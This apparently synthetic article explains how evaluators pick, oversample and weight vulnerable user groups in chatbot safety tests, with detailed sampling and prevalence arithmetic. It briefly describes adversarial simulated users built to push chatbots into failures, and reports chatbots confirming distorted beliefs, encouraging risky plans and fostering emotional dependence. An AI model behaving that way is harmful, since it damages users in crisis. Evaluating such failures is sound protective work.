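# Prioritizing vulnerable and high-risk users in chatbot safety testing

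## Why some kinds of users are tested more than others

In a chatbot safety test, an evaluator holds trial conversations with a chatbot and counts how often its replies could hurt the user. Developers run these tests before releasing a model, and outside researchers run them on models already in use. Many of the tests cover ordinary conversations about health, money, loneliness or despair, in which nobody is trying to misuse the system and the person at risk is the user.

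A user is vulnerable if something about them or their situation makes the same reply more likely to harm them than other users, or makes the harm worse. Examples include being fifteen, hearing voices, or having nobody to call for help. The most vulnerable people are often a very small part of a large chatbot's users, so a test that samples everyone equally will include few of them. Evaluators therefore sort users into groups, called strata, and oversample some groups, which means giving those groups far more test conversations than their share of users would warrant.

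### The parts of a safety test

To test a chatbot, an evaluator first writes a profile of the test user that describes their lasting traits, their present state and what they want from the conversation. The evaluator then either recruits someone who fits the profile or instructs a language model, called a simulated user, to play the part.

In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health interactions*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) describe a complete test of this kind, called SIM-VAIL. They created 30 user profiles by pairing five psychological vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six things a user might want from a chatbot, such as agreement with a distorted belief or help with a risky plan. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 played each profile three times with each of nine chatbots,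 for a total of 810 conversations. Each conversation ended when the model playing the user judged that the chatbot had failed in a clinically relevant way, or after ten turns, each consisting of one user message and the chatbot's reply.

The number of turns matters because harm can build up over a conversation. In SIM-VAIL, scores for concerning behaviour rose as conversations went on, and a test that stops after one reply cannot detect this increase. Single-turn tests remain common because a fixed list of questions takes few resources and is easy to repeat, but longer tests are spreading. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) uses 20-turn conversations, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the company's flagship model, includes extended conversations with simulated users on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm.

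A judge, either a person or a language model, then scores the chatbot's replies against a written standard. In the companion-chatbot test, the judge model marks whether each reply recognised, partly recognised or missed the risk the user had disclosed. OpenAI uses judge models that check replies against its own policies. It is unclear how far to trust such scores. Weilnhammer and colleagues compared their judge model with 27 clinicians and found a correlation of 0.49 between the model and an individual clinician, against 0.41 between two clinicians who rated the same reply. The model did about as well as another clinician would, but that is a modest standard because the clinicians agreed only loosely with each other.

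The failure rate is the share of conversations in which the chatbot behaves unsafely by the judge's standard, but some published figures count single replies instead. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that 99.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies in simulated mental-health conversations broke no policy. If the unsafe replies fell at random, about 9% of ten-reply conversations would contain at least one. Real failures probably cluster in certain conversations, which would lower that figure, but the rate per conversation could still be far from 0.9%. Both OpenAI and Weilnhammer and colleagues also tested the model without some of the finished product's safeguards, so users might see fewer failures.

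The test budget limits all of this, whether it is counted in conversations, money or expert time. Conversations between two language models cost little compared with clinicians' time. SIM-VAIL's judge model produced 82,277 ratings of single turns, while the clinicians who checked it supplied 488.

### The same advice to two people

The same chatbot reply can be harmless to one user and dangerous to another. Suppose a user writes that everything has become too much and asks what to do, and the chatbot suggests a weekend alone with the phone off. This is harmless, and may even help, if the user is a secure adult who is tired from work and whose friends will still be there on Monday. But if the user has been thinking about suicide, and the only person who would notice a change is a sister who calls every evening, the advice removes the one protection that user has. A judge who sees only the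 text of the exchange must give both replies the same score.

*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran et al., 2025) measured how much a chatbot's safety score can depend on whether the evaluator knows who the user is. The researchers collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to general questions about health and money. A judge model scored each answer on a seven-point safety scale, once with no information about the user and once with a user profile. Health care and finance professionals wrote the profiles to represent low, medium and high vulnerability. Without a profile, the typical score was 5, "safe". With the profile of a highly vulnerable user, the same answers scored about 3, "somewhat unsafe". One answer gave sensible advice on losing weight, including regular weighing and a calorie deficit, but the profile described a 17-year-old who had recently regained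 her weight after anorexia.

The size of the drop is somewhat uncertain because Kempermann and colleagues did not check their judge model against human experts. Their scoring instructions also let the judge take off a point for users with many constraints, so part of the two-point gap may come from the instructions rather than the advice. The direction of the effect is more certain because it appeared for all three chatbots and in both subjects.

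Here the same replies had different consequences. A chatbot may also reply differently to a vulnerable person. To detect this, an evaluator needs control users, who match the vulnerable test users but lack the vulnerability. Weilnhammer and colleagues used as controls psychologically healthy adults with the same six aims, and the chatbots' behaviour towards them was significantly less worrying.

### Why copying real traffic fails

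The simplest way to divide a fixed number of test conversations among groups of users is by each group's share of the user population. Statisticians call this proportional allocation. It seems fair and works well enough for common groups.

Sampling test users in proportion to their share of the user population yields too few from rare groups for reliable results. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A proportional sample of 10,000 test users would contain about seven of them, and chance alone could easily make it three or thirteen.

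Seven people are too few to support a conclusion about the group. If the chatbot failed one in ten of the group's members, an alarming rate, a test with seven of them would still have a 48% chance of recording no failures. Seven conversations without a failure are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true failure rate as high as 35%. To lower that limit to 1%, an evaluator would need about 300 conversations without a failure, all with members of the group. Finding 300 members by proportional sampling would mean testing nearly 430,000 users, most of them from groups that the evaluator already had enough data on.

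A small share of users can also be a large number of people. The Decoder's news report *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* multiplies the estimate by roughly 800 million weekly users to get about 560,000 people a week.

Because the relevant conversations are so rare, OpenAI supplements measurements of real use with tests on scenarios it selects as likely to go wrong. It warns that error rates in those tests do not represent average traffic. An evaluator therefore has to decide what a sample is for before choosing how to draw it.

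### What the sample is for

The right sample of users depends on the purpose of the test. An evaluator may want to estimate the total harm that a chatbot does across all its users. Another may want to find as many serious failures as possible so that the developer can fix them. A third may want evidence that the chatbot is acceptably safe for each group separately, such as minors or people in crisis, and not merely safe on average.

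An estimate of total harm needs a probability sample, in which every user or conversation has a known, nonzero chance of selection. Conversations that reach a reviewer because somebody complained or a filter flagged them are not such a sample. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) includes a simulation in which responses that users had rejected entered the sample at about twice the rate of other responses, but the analysis treated the sample as random. The bias did not shrink as the sample grew, so the 95% confidence intervals narrowed around a wrong value and contained the true value much less than 95% of the time.

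OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol come closer to using the right kind of sample. The company sampled past ChatGPT conversations uniformly from users who allow it to use their data, had the new model write a new final reply to each, and counted the replies that broke its policies. Small sets of simulated conversations have no such link to real use. Stamatis, Hull and colleagues (2026) criticize published mental-health safety tests on this ground, because it is unknown how the tests relate to the way people actually write to chatbots. They instead audited more than 20,000 real conversations. Stamatis and Hull have an interest in the matter because they work for Slingshot AI, which makes a mental-health chatbot, but their criticism still holds.

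When evaluators are looking for failures, these priorities reverse. They focus on difficult users and difficult moments, because testing typical traffic would waste the budget. SIM-VAIL took this approach, instructing its simulated users to steer the conversation towards a safety failure while staying in character. Weilnhammer and colleagues describe the result as a "risk floor". It is a minimum for the range of failures, since real patients vary more than 30 profiles can, but not for the failure rate, because most real users are not trying to make the chatbot fail.

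The GPT-5.6 card reports very different improvements on two measurements of mental-health safety. In conversations with adversarial simulated users, unsafe replies fell from 18% for GPT-5.5 to 0.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a twentyfold improvement. In the forecast from real conversations, the share of replies that broke the mental-health policy fell from 0.03% to 0.02%, or by roughly 40%. OpenAI built the adversarial test around cases that its existing models handled badly, which left a lot of room for improvement, while the forecast covers all users, most of whom never mention their mental health. Quoting only the adversarial result would therefore mislead the public about total harm, but an engineer who looked only at the forecast would find almost nothing to repair.

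Real user conversations can still reveal unexpected problems. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* uses one set of replayed conversations both to search for new kinds of misbehaviour and to estimate how common the misbehaviour will be. But OpenAI itself considers purpose-built tests better for rare and severe harms.

Assurance about each group requires enough conversations in every group, whatever its size in the population. The usual starting point is to split the conversations evenly. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), a benchmark on an unrelated subject, uses an even split to check its judge models. It takes 15 items from each of nine language models, and cites the statistician Cochran for the principle that equal numbers give comparable precision in every group. SIM-VAIL also splits its conversations evenly, but tests each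 chatbot on each vulnerability only 18 times. That is plenty for comparing groups across nine chatbots, but too few for a guarantee about one of them, because a chatbot with no failures in 18 conversations could still have a true failure rate of about 15%.

A sample that serves one of these aims well can be poor for another. An evaluator who oversamples vulnerable groups can still estimate total harm by reweighting, which means counting each group's results in proportion to its real share of users. Reweighting cannot correct for choosing unusually hard conversations within a group, because nobody knows how much harder they were than the group's ordinary ones.

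### Prevalence, failure rate and severity

To decide which groups deserve extra conversations, an evaluator needs some measure of the risk that each group carries. A natural one multiplies three factors:

risk from a group = prevalence × failure rate × severity

Prevalence is the group's share of the chatbot's users, and the failure rate is the share of conversations with the group that go wrong. Severity is a weight for how much a failure with this group counts compared with a failure with an ordinary user. Invented figures for the tired adult and the person in crisis can illustrate the formula.

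| | Secure adults | People in crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 99% | 1% |
| Failure rate | 0.2% | 5% |
| Severity weight | 1 | 50 |
| Share of all failures | 80% | 20% |
| Share of risk | 7% | 93% |

One percent of users account for nearly all the risk once failures are weighted by severity, although the largest number of failures involve secure adults.

Which factors matter depends on the aim of the test. A group's contribution to total harm depends on how common its members are among users, how likely their conversations are to go wrong, and how severe the resulting harm is. When the aim is to find serious failures, prevalence doesn't matter, because a conversation with a person in crisis is as likely to go wrong whether such people are 1% of users or 0.01%. When the aim is to be confident that the chatbot is safe for a particular group, testers need a minimum number of conversations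 with that group, even if it contributes little to total harm.

Before the test, the evaluator knows none of the factors with confidence. OpenAI warns that its prevalence estimates may change materially as its methods improve. The failure rate is what the test should measure, and severity rests on a judgment about how much worse one harm is than another. The evaluator therefore relies on a risk prior, a belief about each factor based on earlier tests, clinical knowledge or guesswork, and errors in these beliefs multiply. If the true failure rate for people in crisis were 1% and the right severity weight were 10, each a fifth of the figure in the table, the group's share of the risk would fall from 93% to about a third. That would still be more than thirty times its share of users.

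## Listing the groups that may be at higher risk

Testers have to list the groups before they can estimate how common each one is or how often the chatbot fails it. A group missing from the list is left out of those estimates and gets no share of the test budget, however badly the chatbot treats its members.

Evaluators can draw a first list from psychiatric diagnoses, expert opinion, users' own accounts, complaints and laws. None of these sources exists for chatbot testing, so each includes some groups that matter little here and misses some important ones.

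### Where the first list comes from

Clinical categories are the most developed source for a list of higher-risk groups. A diagnosis comes with an account of how the condition works, which helps evaluators predict which replies will do harm. For SIM-VAIL, Weilnhammer and colleagues chose five conditions that span a broad range of psychiatric risk, and described each through the patterns of thought that therapists associate with it. Their user with obsessive-compulsive disorder cannot tolerate uncertainty, so reassurance that would be kind to most people can strengthen the need to ask again. Their manic user is confident, in a hurry and sleeping little.

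A clinical list leaves out people who have no diagnosis, such as a lonely widower or a healthy fourteen-year-old. It can also omit relevant diagnoses. SIM-VAIL's five diagnoses do not include addiction or eating disorders, although anorexia made ordinary weight-loss advice risky in the test by Kempermann and colleagues.

Experts can describe combinations of problems that no diagnosis covers. The professionals who wrote the user profiles for Kempermann and colleagues had postgraduate degrees and self-reported experience in their field. The researchers asked them to consider money, social support, health and access to resources, and to reserve the highest level of vulnerability for clients with several of these problems at once. The researchers then kept the three best profiles for each level and topic. This method produces believable profiles, but the instructions partly shape which problems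 the experts consider. Each expert also filled in a form of 14 standard demographic factors, which captures lasting circumstances better than short-term distress. Professionals also mostly know people who came to them for help.

*Exploring layers of vulnerability during COVID-19* shows how a list from experts can differ from what people report about their own lives. In Indonesia, Nepal and Vietnam, researchers first asked well-informed local people whom to recruit as vulnerable participants. Their suggestions included people with other illnesses, health workers, wage workers and people in the travel industry. The stories the researchers then collected from communities were harder to sort, because several vulnerabilities often overlapped in one person in ways that depended on their circumstances.

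Users' own accounts can correct an expert list, but they also have gaps. Kempermann and colleagues collected 2,700 Reddit posts about health and money and used a language model to turn the relevant ones into test questions. Such posts reveal problems that people might never take to a professional, but only from people who post. Users also leave out facts about themselves. In a second experiment, 100 regular users of language models per topic ranked 14 personal facts by how likely they would be to mention them when asking for advice, and ten professionals per topic ranked the same facts by their importance for safe advice. The researchers then added up to five of these facts to each question, but the safety scores did not fully recover under either ranking to the level the judge gave when it knew nothing about the user. An evaluator who builds the list only from what people write to chatbots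 can therefore miss a group whose members rarely mention the fact that puts them at risk.

Complaints and incident reports are the best source for harms that nobody predicted, since they begin with something that went wrong. But they only cover harms that somebody noticed and reported. A man whose chatbot has agreed that his neighbours are spying on him will see no reason to complain, and a child may not know how. People with attentive relatives or a lawyer are likely to appear in these reports more often than others. A reported incident is therefore a good reason to add a group to the list, but a lack of reports is weak evidence that a group can be removed.

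### Groups named in law

Two provisions of the European Union's AI Act mention vulnerable people, and they affect a general chatbot in different ways. According to the disability-services network EPR, Article 5(1)(b) prohibits AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation in order to distort that person's behaviour and cause harm. The article also covers systems that have this effect unintentionally, if the harm is significant. The prohibition applies to general chatbots as well as specialised products, and it took effect on February 2, 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that the neighbouring ban on manipulative techniques applies even when nobody intended to manipulate. Neither ban requires developers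 to run tests on the groups it protects, although testing is an obvious way to find out whether a chatbot breaks the rule.

Article 9(9) comes closer to a testing duty. Under *Article 9 risk management system*, providers must test high-risk AI systems against metrics and thresholds that they set in advance. When they manage the system's risks, they must also consider whether it is likely to harm people under 18 and, "as appropriate, other vulnerable groups". Article 9(9) does not name those other groups.

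This duty usually does not apply to a general chatbot. The Act sorts AI systems by their use, and *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, a published introduction to it, places chatbots among the systems with transparency duties. Their providers must make sure people know they are talking to a machine. A chatbot that a bank used to judge creditworthiness would be high-risk, but the same model answering questions about loneliness normally would not. The Digital Omnibus, a law amending the Act, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

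California's Senate Bill 243, signed in October 2025 and in effect since January 1, 2026, is narrower but more concrete. It applies to companion chatbots, meaning systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Operators must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the user is talking to an AI, remind them to take a break at least every three hours, and take measures against sexually explicit images. From July 2027, operators must also report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. It is debatable whether the law covers general assistants, because the definition depends on what a system can do and many assistants now remember earlier conversations. The law requires safeguards for minors and users who express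 suicidal thoughts, but it does not require operators to test with a minimum number of users from either group.

These laws settle little about who belongs on a test list beyond minors, disabled people, people in difficult social or economic situations, and people expressing suicidal thoughts. None of them mentions mania, bereavement or isolation, so an evaluator who tested only the groups in these laws would miss several of those that chatbots seem most likely to harm.

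### Labels and layers

The practice of protecting people as members of vulnerable groups comes largely from medical research ethics. The Belmont Report, published by a US national commission in 1979, gave racial minorities, poor people, the very sick and people in institutions as examples. Many later rules also listed groups. Grigis, Beretta and colleagues (2025) reviewed 79 policy documents in *Vulnerability in research ethics* and found that 72 identified vulnerable groups but only ten defined vulnerability. Twenty of the documents listed groups without further explanation. Children appeared in twelve of those lists, and prisoners, people with cognitive impairments and people with mental disabilities appeared in six each.

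Copying such a list into a chatbot test would also carry over the reasons for choosing its groups. Grigis and colleagues found that 65 of the documents explained vulnerability by problems with informed consent, and only 30 by a higher chance of harm. A prisoner belongs on a research list because the prison can make it hard for him to refuse. An evaluator can learn very little from that about whether a chatbot's advice on sleep would hurt him.

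In 2009 the bioethicist Florencia Luna proposed thinking of vulnerability as layers that a person can gain or lose as their situation changes, rather than as a label on a whole population. *Vulnerability in the Context of Migration* retells her example of a woman who is vulnerable because she lives in a country that restricts women's reproductive rights, not simply because she is a woman. If she is also poor and illiterate, she has further layers that a wealthy, educated woman in the same country lacks.

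*Investigating assumptions of vulnerability* (Palk, Bitta and colleagues, 2020) sets out Luna's method step by step and applies it to psychiatric inpatients. An ethics committee first identifies a person's layers of vulnerability and ranks them by how harmful and how likely their consequences are. It then looks for the trigger that would turn each layer into actual harm. Finally, it looks for cascades, in which one layer creates or worsens others. In the paper's example, a student with an undiagnosed psychiatric disorder cannot concentrate, fails her course and leaves university, which worsens her symptoms and strains her relationships until she is isolated.

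The label "inpatient" can be a poor guide to how vulnerable someone is. Ethics committees often treat psychiatric inpatients as less able to consent than outpatients, and sometimes exclude them from studies. Palk and colleagues point out that many people with schizophrenia score as well as control participants on tests of decision-making capacity, and that a patient's capacity can rise and fall during a single hospital stay. An inpatient with regular medication and support may be more stable than an outpatient with neither. Likewise, a chatbot evaluator who recruits "people with schizophrenia" will get some users who are currently well and some who are hearing voices.

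Luna's critics want more structure than layers provide. Lange, Rogers and Dodds (2013), in *Vulnerability in research ethics*, propose a typology of the sources of vulnerability, in which each source creates its own duties for the researcher. The first duty is to avoid making people more vulnerable. A related typology, which *Supporting the development of critical data literacies in higher education* applies to students, separates inherent vulnerability, which comes from being human and having a body, from situational vulnerability. It adds a third kind, pathogenic vulnerability, which attempts to help can cause. An example would be a companion chatbot that eases someone's loneliness so well that they stop calling their friends. Luna rejects taxonomies of this sort, and Palk and colleagues warn that a committee relying only on one may treat it as a checklist and overlook how different sources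 of vulnerability interact.

Other critics doubt that the concept of vulnerability is useful. Wrigley (2014), in *An Eliminativist Approach to Vulnerability*, argues that the word merely draws attention to certain problems, which better understood ethical concepts then explain. *The concept of ‘vulnerability’ in research ethics* replies that the word is still useful if people would otherwise miss those problems. In discussing research after disasters, *Familiar ethical issues amplified* raises the worry that the concept stops being useful when it applies to everyone. This is a difficulty for using layers of vulnerability in chatbot testing, since nearly every user is sometimes tired, lonely or ill.

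Labels work well for a test list because an evaluator can count people under them and give each group a share of the budget. Layers describe real people better, but an evaluator who followed Luna strictly would judge every case separately and have no fixed groups to divide the budget between. Wrigley's objection suggests a check on either kind of list. The evaluator writes the expected harm beside each group, along with the kind of reply that would cause it, such as "people with eating disorders, because calorie targets can restart the illness". If nobody can name both for a group, it probably does not need its own test conversations.

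### Trait, state and intent

A workable compromise is to sort test users by trait, state and intent, which change at different speeds. Traits, such as age and most diagnoses, last for years or for life. States, such as suicidal crisis, mania and early bereavement, last for hours, weeks or months. Intent is what the person wants from a particular conversation, such as agreement with a belief, permission to do something risky, or company.

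SIM-VAIL's grid separates who the user is from what the user seeks, but its first dimension mixes lasting traits, such as insecure attachment (a pattern of fearing abandonment), with temporary states, such as mania. The difference matters for testing because someone with bipolar disorder is manic only some of the time.

Consider an invented user, a 29-year-old woman with bipolar disorder who lives alone and talks to the same chatbot all year.

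| | State | Intent | Main danger in a reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Well | Advice on two job offers | Little more than for anyone else |
| June | Manic, sleeping three hours a night | Permission to put her savings into a business | Encouragement that costs her the savings |
| September | Depressed and in debt | Company late at night | Becoming a substitute for the people she has stopped seeing |

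Her trait is the same in every row, so a list based only on diagnosis would group all three conversations together and average the dangerous ones with the harmless one, even though "trust your instincts" would be fine advice in March and could be disastrous in June. A list based only on state would group her March conversation with those of ordinary users, which is reasonable for the job offers but would be a mistake if she had asked whether she could stop taking her medication.

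She can also move between groups within a single conversation. In September she may begin by wanting company and, an hour later, ask whether her family would be better off without her. The evaluator has to assign her to a group before the conversation begins, because that is when the test budget is divided. It makes sense to classify her by her state and intent at the start and to record any change separately. If the evaluator instead classified conversations by their worst moment, a chatbot that made people desperate would move conversations from the company group to the crisis group, and the company group would look safer than it was.

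### How many groups

Combining traits, states and intents quickly increases the number of groups. For example, five traits (under 18, bipolar disorder, psychotic disorder, eating disorder, and none of these), four states (stable, in suicidal crisis, in an acute manic or psychotic episode, and recently bereaved) and the six intents in SIM-VAIL give 5 × 4 × 6 = 120 groups.

A budget of 1,200 conversations allows ten per cell. If the chatbot never fails in a cell's ten conversations, its true failure rate with those users could still be as high as 26%. Lowering that limit to 1% in every cell would take about 36,000 conversations for each new version of the chatbot. Language models could hold that many conversations, but clinicians could check only a small fraction.

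Having too few groups causes a different problem. Suppose an evaluator has a single group called "people with mental illness", half of them users with obsessive-compulsive disorder and half manic users. If the chatbot fails 1% of the users with obsessive-compulsive disorder and 15% of the manic users, the group's failure rate is 8%, which is far from the rate for either half. The group's rate also depends on the mix of users. If the next test included nine users with obsessive-compulsive disorder for every manic user, the rate would fall to 2.4%, and the chatbot would seem much safer even though it hadn't changed.

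Part of the solution is to report results for each trait, state and intent rather than for every combination. Across the full grid of 1,200 conversations, each trait appears in 240, each state in 300 and each intent in 200. No failures in a trait's 240 conversations would put the upper limit on its failure rate at about 1.2%, though only for the evaluator's mix of states and intents. These broader figures can hide a dangerous combination, and Weilnhammer and colleagues found that the effect of a user's vulnerability depended on the user's intent.

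The evaluator can also test fewer combinations. Thirty well-chosen profiles are enough to include every pairing of trait and intent, trait and state, and state and intent, so each profile would get 40 conversations instead of ten. This design would miss a failure that occurs only with a particular trait, state and intent together, unless that combination was among the thirty. Evaluators should therefore add any combination they already have reason to fear, such as a teenager in crisis who wants help hiding it from their parents.

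In most tests, I expect about ten groups, each with its own share of the budget, to be more useful than 120 groups. Splitting 1,200 conversations evenly among ten groups would give each one 120 conversations, and a group with no observed failures would have an upper limit of about 2.5% on its failure rate.

Profiles within a group can still vary in state and intent, so having fewer groups doesn't have to mean fewer kinds of test user. Two groups should be listed separately if the chatbot would harm them in different ways, or if the developer would respond to a failure differently. Mania and psychosis should be separate because users with mania need replies that slow down a risky plan, while users with psychosis need replies that do not confirm a false belief. Grief over a parent and grief over a spouse probably don't need separate groups.

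Finally, each user must belong to exactly one group, or the evaluator will count some people twice when reweighting the results. A 16-year-old in suicidal crisis, for example, fits two groups on almost any list. The evaluator can give such users their own group or rank the groups, for example by counting everyone under 18 as a minor and keeping the crisis group for adults. Either rule works if the evaluator sets it before the test and uses it again when estimating how common each group is. The list also needs a group for everyone else, which will include ordinary users and any high-risk users the evaluator didn't think of.

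## Estimating how common each group is

Evaluators use a group's prevalence to divide the testing budget and to reweight the results. A prevalence estimate that is three times too high therefore triples the group's contribution to estimated total harm.

Developers could make the best estimates because they have access to the conversations, but they have published few. Everyone else relies mostly on surveys, which describe the general public rather than the users of a particular chatbot.

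### OpenAI's weekly shares

OpenAI's October 2025 post estimating how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress is still the most detailed account from a developer. OpenAI began with psychosis and mania because they are relatively common among mental health emergencies and their symptoms tend to be intense. Depression is more common, but the company reasoned that its existing work on suicide and self-harm already covered the most acute cases. It also measured emotional reliance, which includes exclusive attachment to the chatbot at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations.

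| Signs in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs, including suicidal thoughts) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

OpenAI gave no shares for eating disorders, bereavement or isolation, which does not mean that they are rarer.

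The user shares add up to 0.37%, but some people show more than one kind of sign, such as self-harm and emotional reliance. The share of users with at least one sign could therefore be anywhere from 0.15% to 0.37%. OpenAI did not report the size of the overlap, so an evaluator who puts each user in only one group has to guess where these people belong.

The shares of messages are smaller than the shares of users because someone in a manic episode also sends messages that show no signs of mania, such as requests for recipes. If people with signs of psychosis or mania send as many messages as other users, about one in seven of their messages shows those signs. The same calculation does not work for suicide, because OpenAI counted both explicit and implicit signs in messages but only explicit signs in users. Neither column gives the share of conversations, which an evaluator needs to reweight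 a failure rate measured per conversation.

A weekly share is not comparable with a figure from a health survey that asks about the past year. If 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania each week, the yearly share could be anywhere from 0.07%, if they are the same people every week, to 3.6%, if they are different people each week. The weekly share suits a test meant to represent a typical week.

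OpenAI warned that its estimates may change materially and that later measurements may not be directly comparable with earlier ones. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put the number of weekly users above 900 million and announced tests that simulate long conversations, but gave no new shares. If the old rate still held, about 630,000 of 900 million users would show possible signs of psychosis or mania each week. Later figures from the company mostly describe the chatbot's behaviour. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reported in October 2026 that newer models followed policy in about 99% of replies in simulated self-harm conversations, against 86% for an earlier model.

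### Test scores that look like rates

The October 2025 post and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) also give scores from the company's deliberately difficult tests, which had more than 1,000 conversations in each area. In the mental health test, the August version of GPT-5 replied acceptably in 27% of cases and the October version in about 92%. In the emotional reliance test, the score rose from 51% to 98%.

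These scores can't be combined with the prevalence estimates to calculate how many people got a bad reply. The August model failed 73% of the mental health test, but the test included only selected hard cases, so it doesn't measure how often the model failed the rest of the group. Applying the 73% to the 0.07% of users with possible signs of psychosis or mania, about 560,000 people a week, would give some 400,000 people a week, which the test results don't support.

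Applying a fixed discount to the test scores would not give real rates either. In the mental health test, unacceptable replies fell by 89% between the two versions, while OpenAI estimated a fall of 65% in real traffic. For suicide and self-harm, the falls were similar, at 61% in the test and an estimated 65% in real traffic.

### Counting rare cases with an imperfect classifier

Nobody can read the conversations of hundreds of millions of people, so developers use a classifier, a program that flags conversations showing signs of a condition. The classifier can miss true cases or flag people who don't have the condition. Sensitivity, which OpenAI calls recall, is the share of true cases it flags, and specificity is the share of everyone else it leaves unflagged.

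Suppose that 0.07% of users are in psychosis or mania, and that a classifier has 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity. In a million users there are 700 true cases, and the classifier flags 630 of them. It also mistakenly flags 0.1% of the other 999,300 users, or about 999 people. Of the 1,629 flagged users, 630 are true cases, so the precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 39%. The flagged users make up 0.16% of the million, more than twice the true prevalence.

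An evaluator who knows both error rates can correct for them:

true prevalence = (share flagged − false-flag rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-flag rate)

The false-flag rate is 100% minus the specificity, or 0.1% here. The formula gives (0.163% − 0.1%) ÷ (90% − 0.1%), which recovers the true 0.07%. But with the same 1,629 flags and the same sensitivity, small changes in the assumed specificity give very different estimates.

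| Assumed specificity | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|
| 99.85% | 0.014% |
| 99.90% | 0.070% |
| 99.95% | 0.126% |

To measure a false-flag rate of 0.1% to within 0.02 percentage points, reviewers would have to check about 96,000 people without the condition. Checking a random sample of flagged users takes much less work. If reviewers judged 400 of them, they could estimate the precision as between about 34% and 43%, which implies roughly 550 to 710 correctly flagged users per million.

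That check doesn't find the 70 people the classifier missed. They are about one in 14,000 of the unflagged users, so a random sample of 10,000 would include none of them about half the time. Reviewers can find more of them by lowering the classifier's threshold and reading the conversations it newly flags, although this will still miss people whose conversations show no signs.

False flags also build up when a developer classifies single messages and then counts every user with at least one flag. If the classifier wrongly flagged one ordinary message in 10,000, and the errors were independent, about 0.5% of people who sent 50 messages in a week would be falsely flagged that week. That is seven times the prevalence in the example.

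OpenAI acknowledges that it must tolerate some false flags to detect a useful share of real cases. It did not publish its classifiers' error rates with the October estimates or say whether it had corrected for them. The true share of users showing signs of psychosis or mania could therefore be well below or well above 0.07%.

### Vulnerability in Claude conversations

Anthropic has data on a broader kind of vulnerability. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied how conversations with Claude could distort people's beliefs, replace their value judgments or lead them to act against their values. They also recorded users' vulnerability because they expected it to make these effects more likely.

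They drew a random sample of 1,499,397 consumer conversations from December 12 to 19, 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed those with little relevance, such as purely technical requests, which left 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the user's vulnerability in each remaining conversation on a four-level scale:

- None means a stable user with good judgment, adequate support and manageable stress.
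- Mild means some stress, with coping and support intact.
- Moderate means acute distress, a major disruption in life or impaired decision-making.
- Severe means extreme vulnerability, such as an acute crisis or an imminent danger.

In its summary of the study, Anthropic estimates that about 1 in 40 conversations involved mild vulnerability, 1 in 55 moderate and 1 in 330 severe, or nearly 5% in total. About 1 in 1,200 conversations showed severe attachment to Claude, and 1 in 2,500 showed severe dependence on it.

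Severe vulnerability, found in 0.3% of conversations, differs from what OpenAI counted. It includes domestic abuse and the collapse of several parts of a person's life at once, as well as suicidal crisis. The figure is also a share of conversations rather than people, and one person in a bad week may start one long conversation or many short ones.

Sharma and colleagues compared the ratings of their classifier, Opus, with a human's on 50 conversations, using seven scales including vulnerability. Opus chose the same level as the human in 74% of the 350 ratings and came within one level in 96%. This is reasonable agreement for a subjective judgment, but the severe rate could still be inaccurate. The 50 conversations came from English-language user feedback, and the researchers deliberately included many that an earlier classifier had rated severe. In ordinary traffic, moderate conversations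 outnumber severe ones by six to one. If Opus rated 5% of the moderate ones as severe, those mistakes would make up about 30% of the severe category.

Fiction also makes vulnerable users harder to count. One cluster of conversations rated moderately vulnerable consisted of long role-plays about characters who were suicidal, abused or panicking, and in most of them it was unclear whether the user was distressed. In an earlier study of emotional conversations, Anthropic excluded content-creation requests after finding many of them in its first validation sample.

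The initial screening causes an error in the other direction. In a check on 5,000 conversations with user feedback, it removed 9% of the conversations with moderate or severe vulnerability, attachment, dependence or deference to the AI as an authority.

These rates may also go out of date quickly. Signs of vulnerability became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in more than 500,000 conversations on which users had left feedback. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether the people leaving feedback had become more vulnerable or users had become more willing to talk about their troubles. Greater willingness would raise the measured prevalence even if the number of people at risk had not changed.

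### Surveys of health and chatbot use

A survey can count people who never mention their condition to a chatbot, but it counts them in the general population. To convert a population rate into a share of a chatbot's users, the evaluator also needs to know how often the group uses the chatbot:

share among users = share of the population × (the group's rate of use ÷ everyone's rate of use)

In the past year, 23.4% of American adults had a mental illness, according to a Mental Health America report cited in EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says*. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) cites a survey in which 52% of Americans used chatbots weekly. Based on these figures, people with a mental illness would make up 29% of weekly users if 65% of them used chatbots weekly, but 18% if only 40% did.

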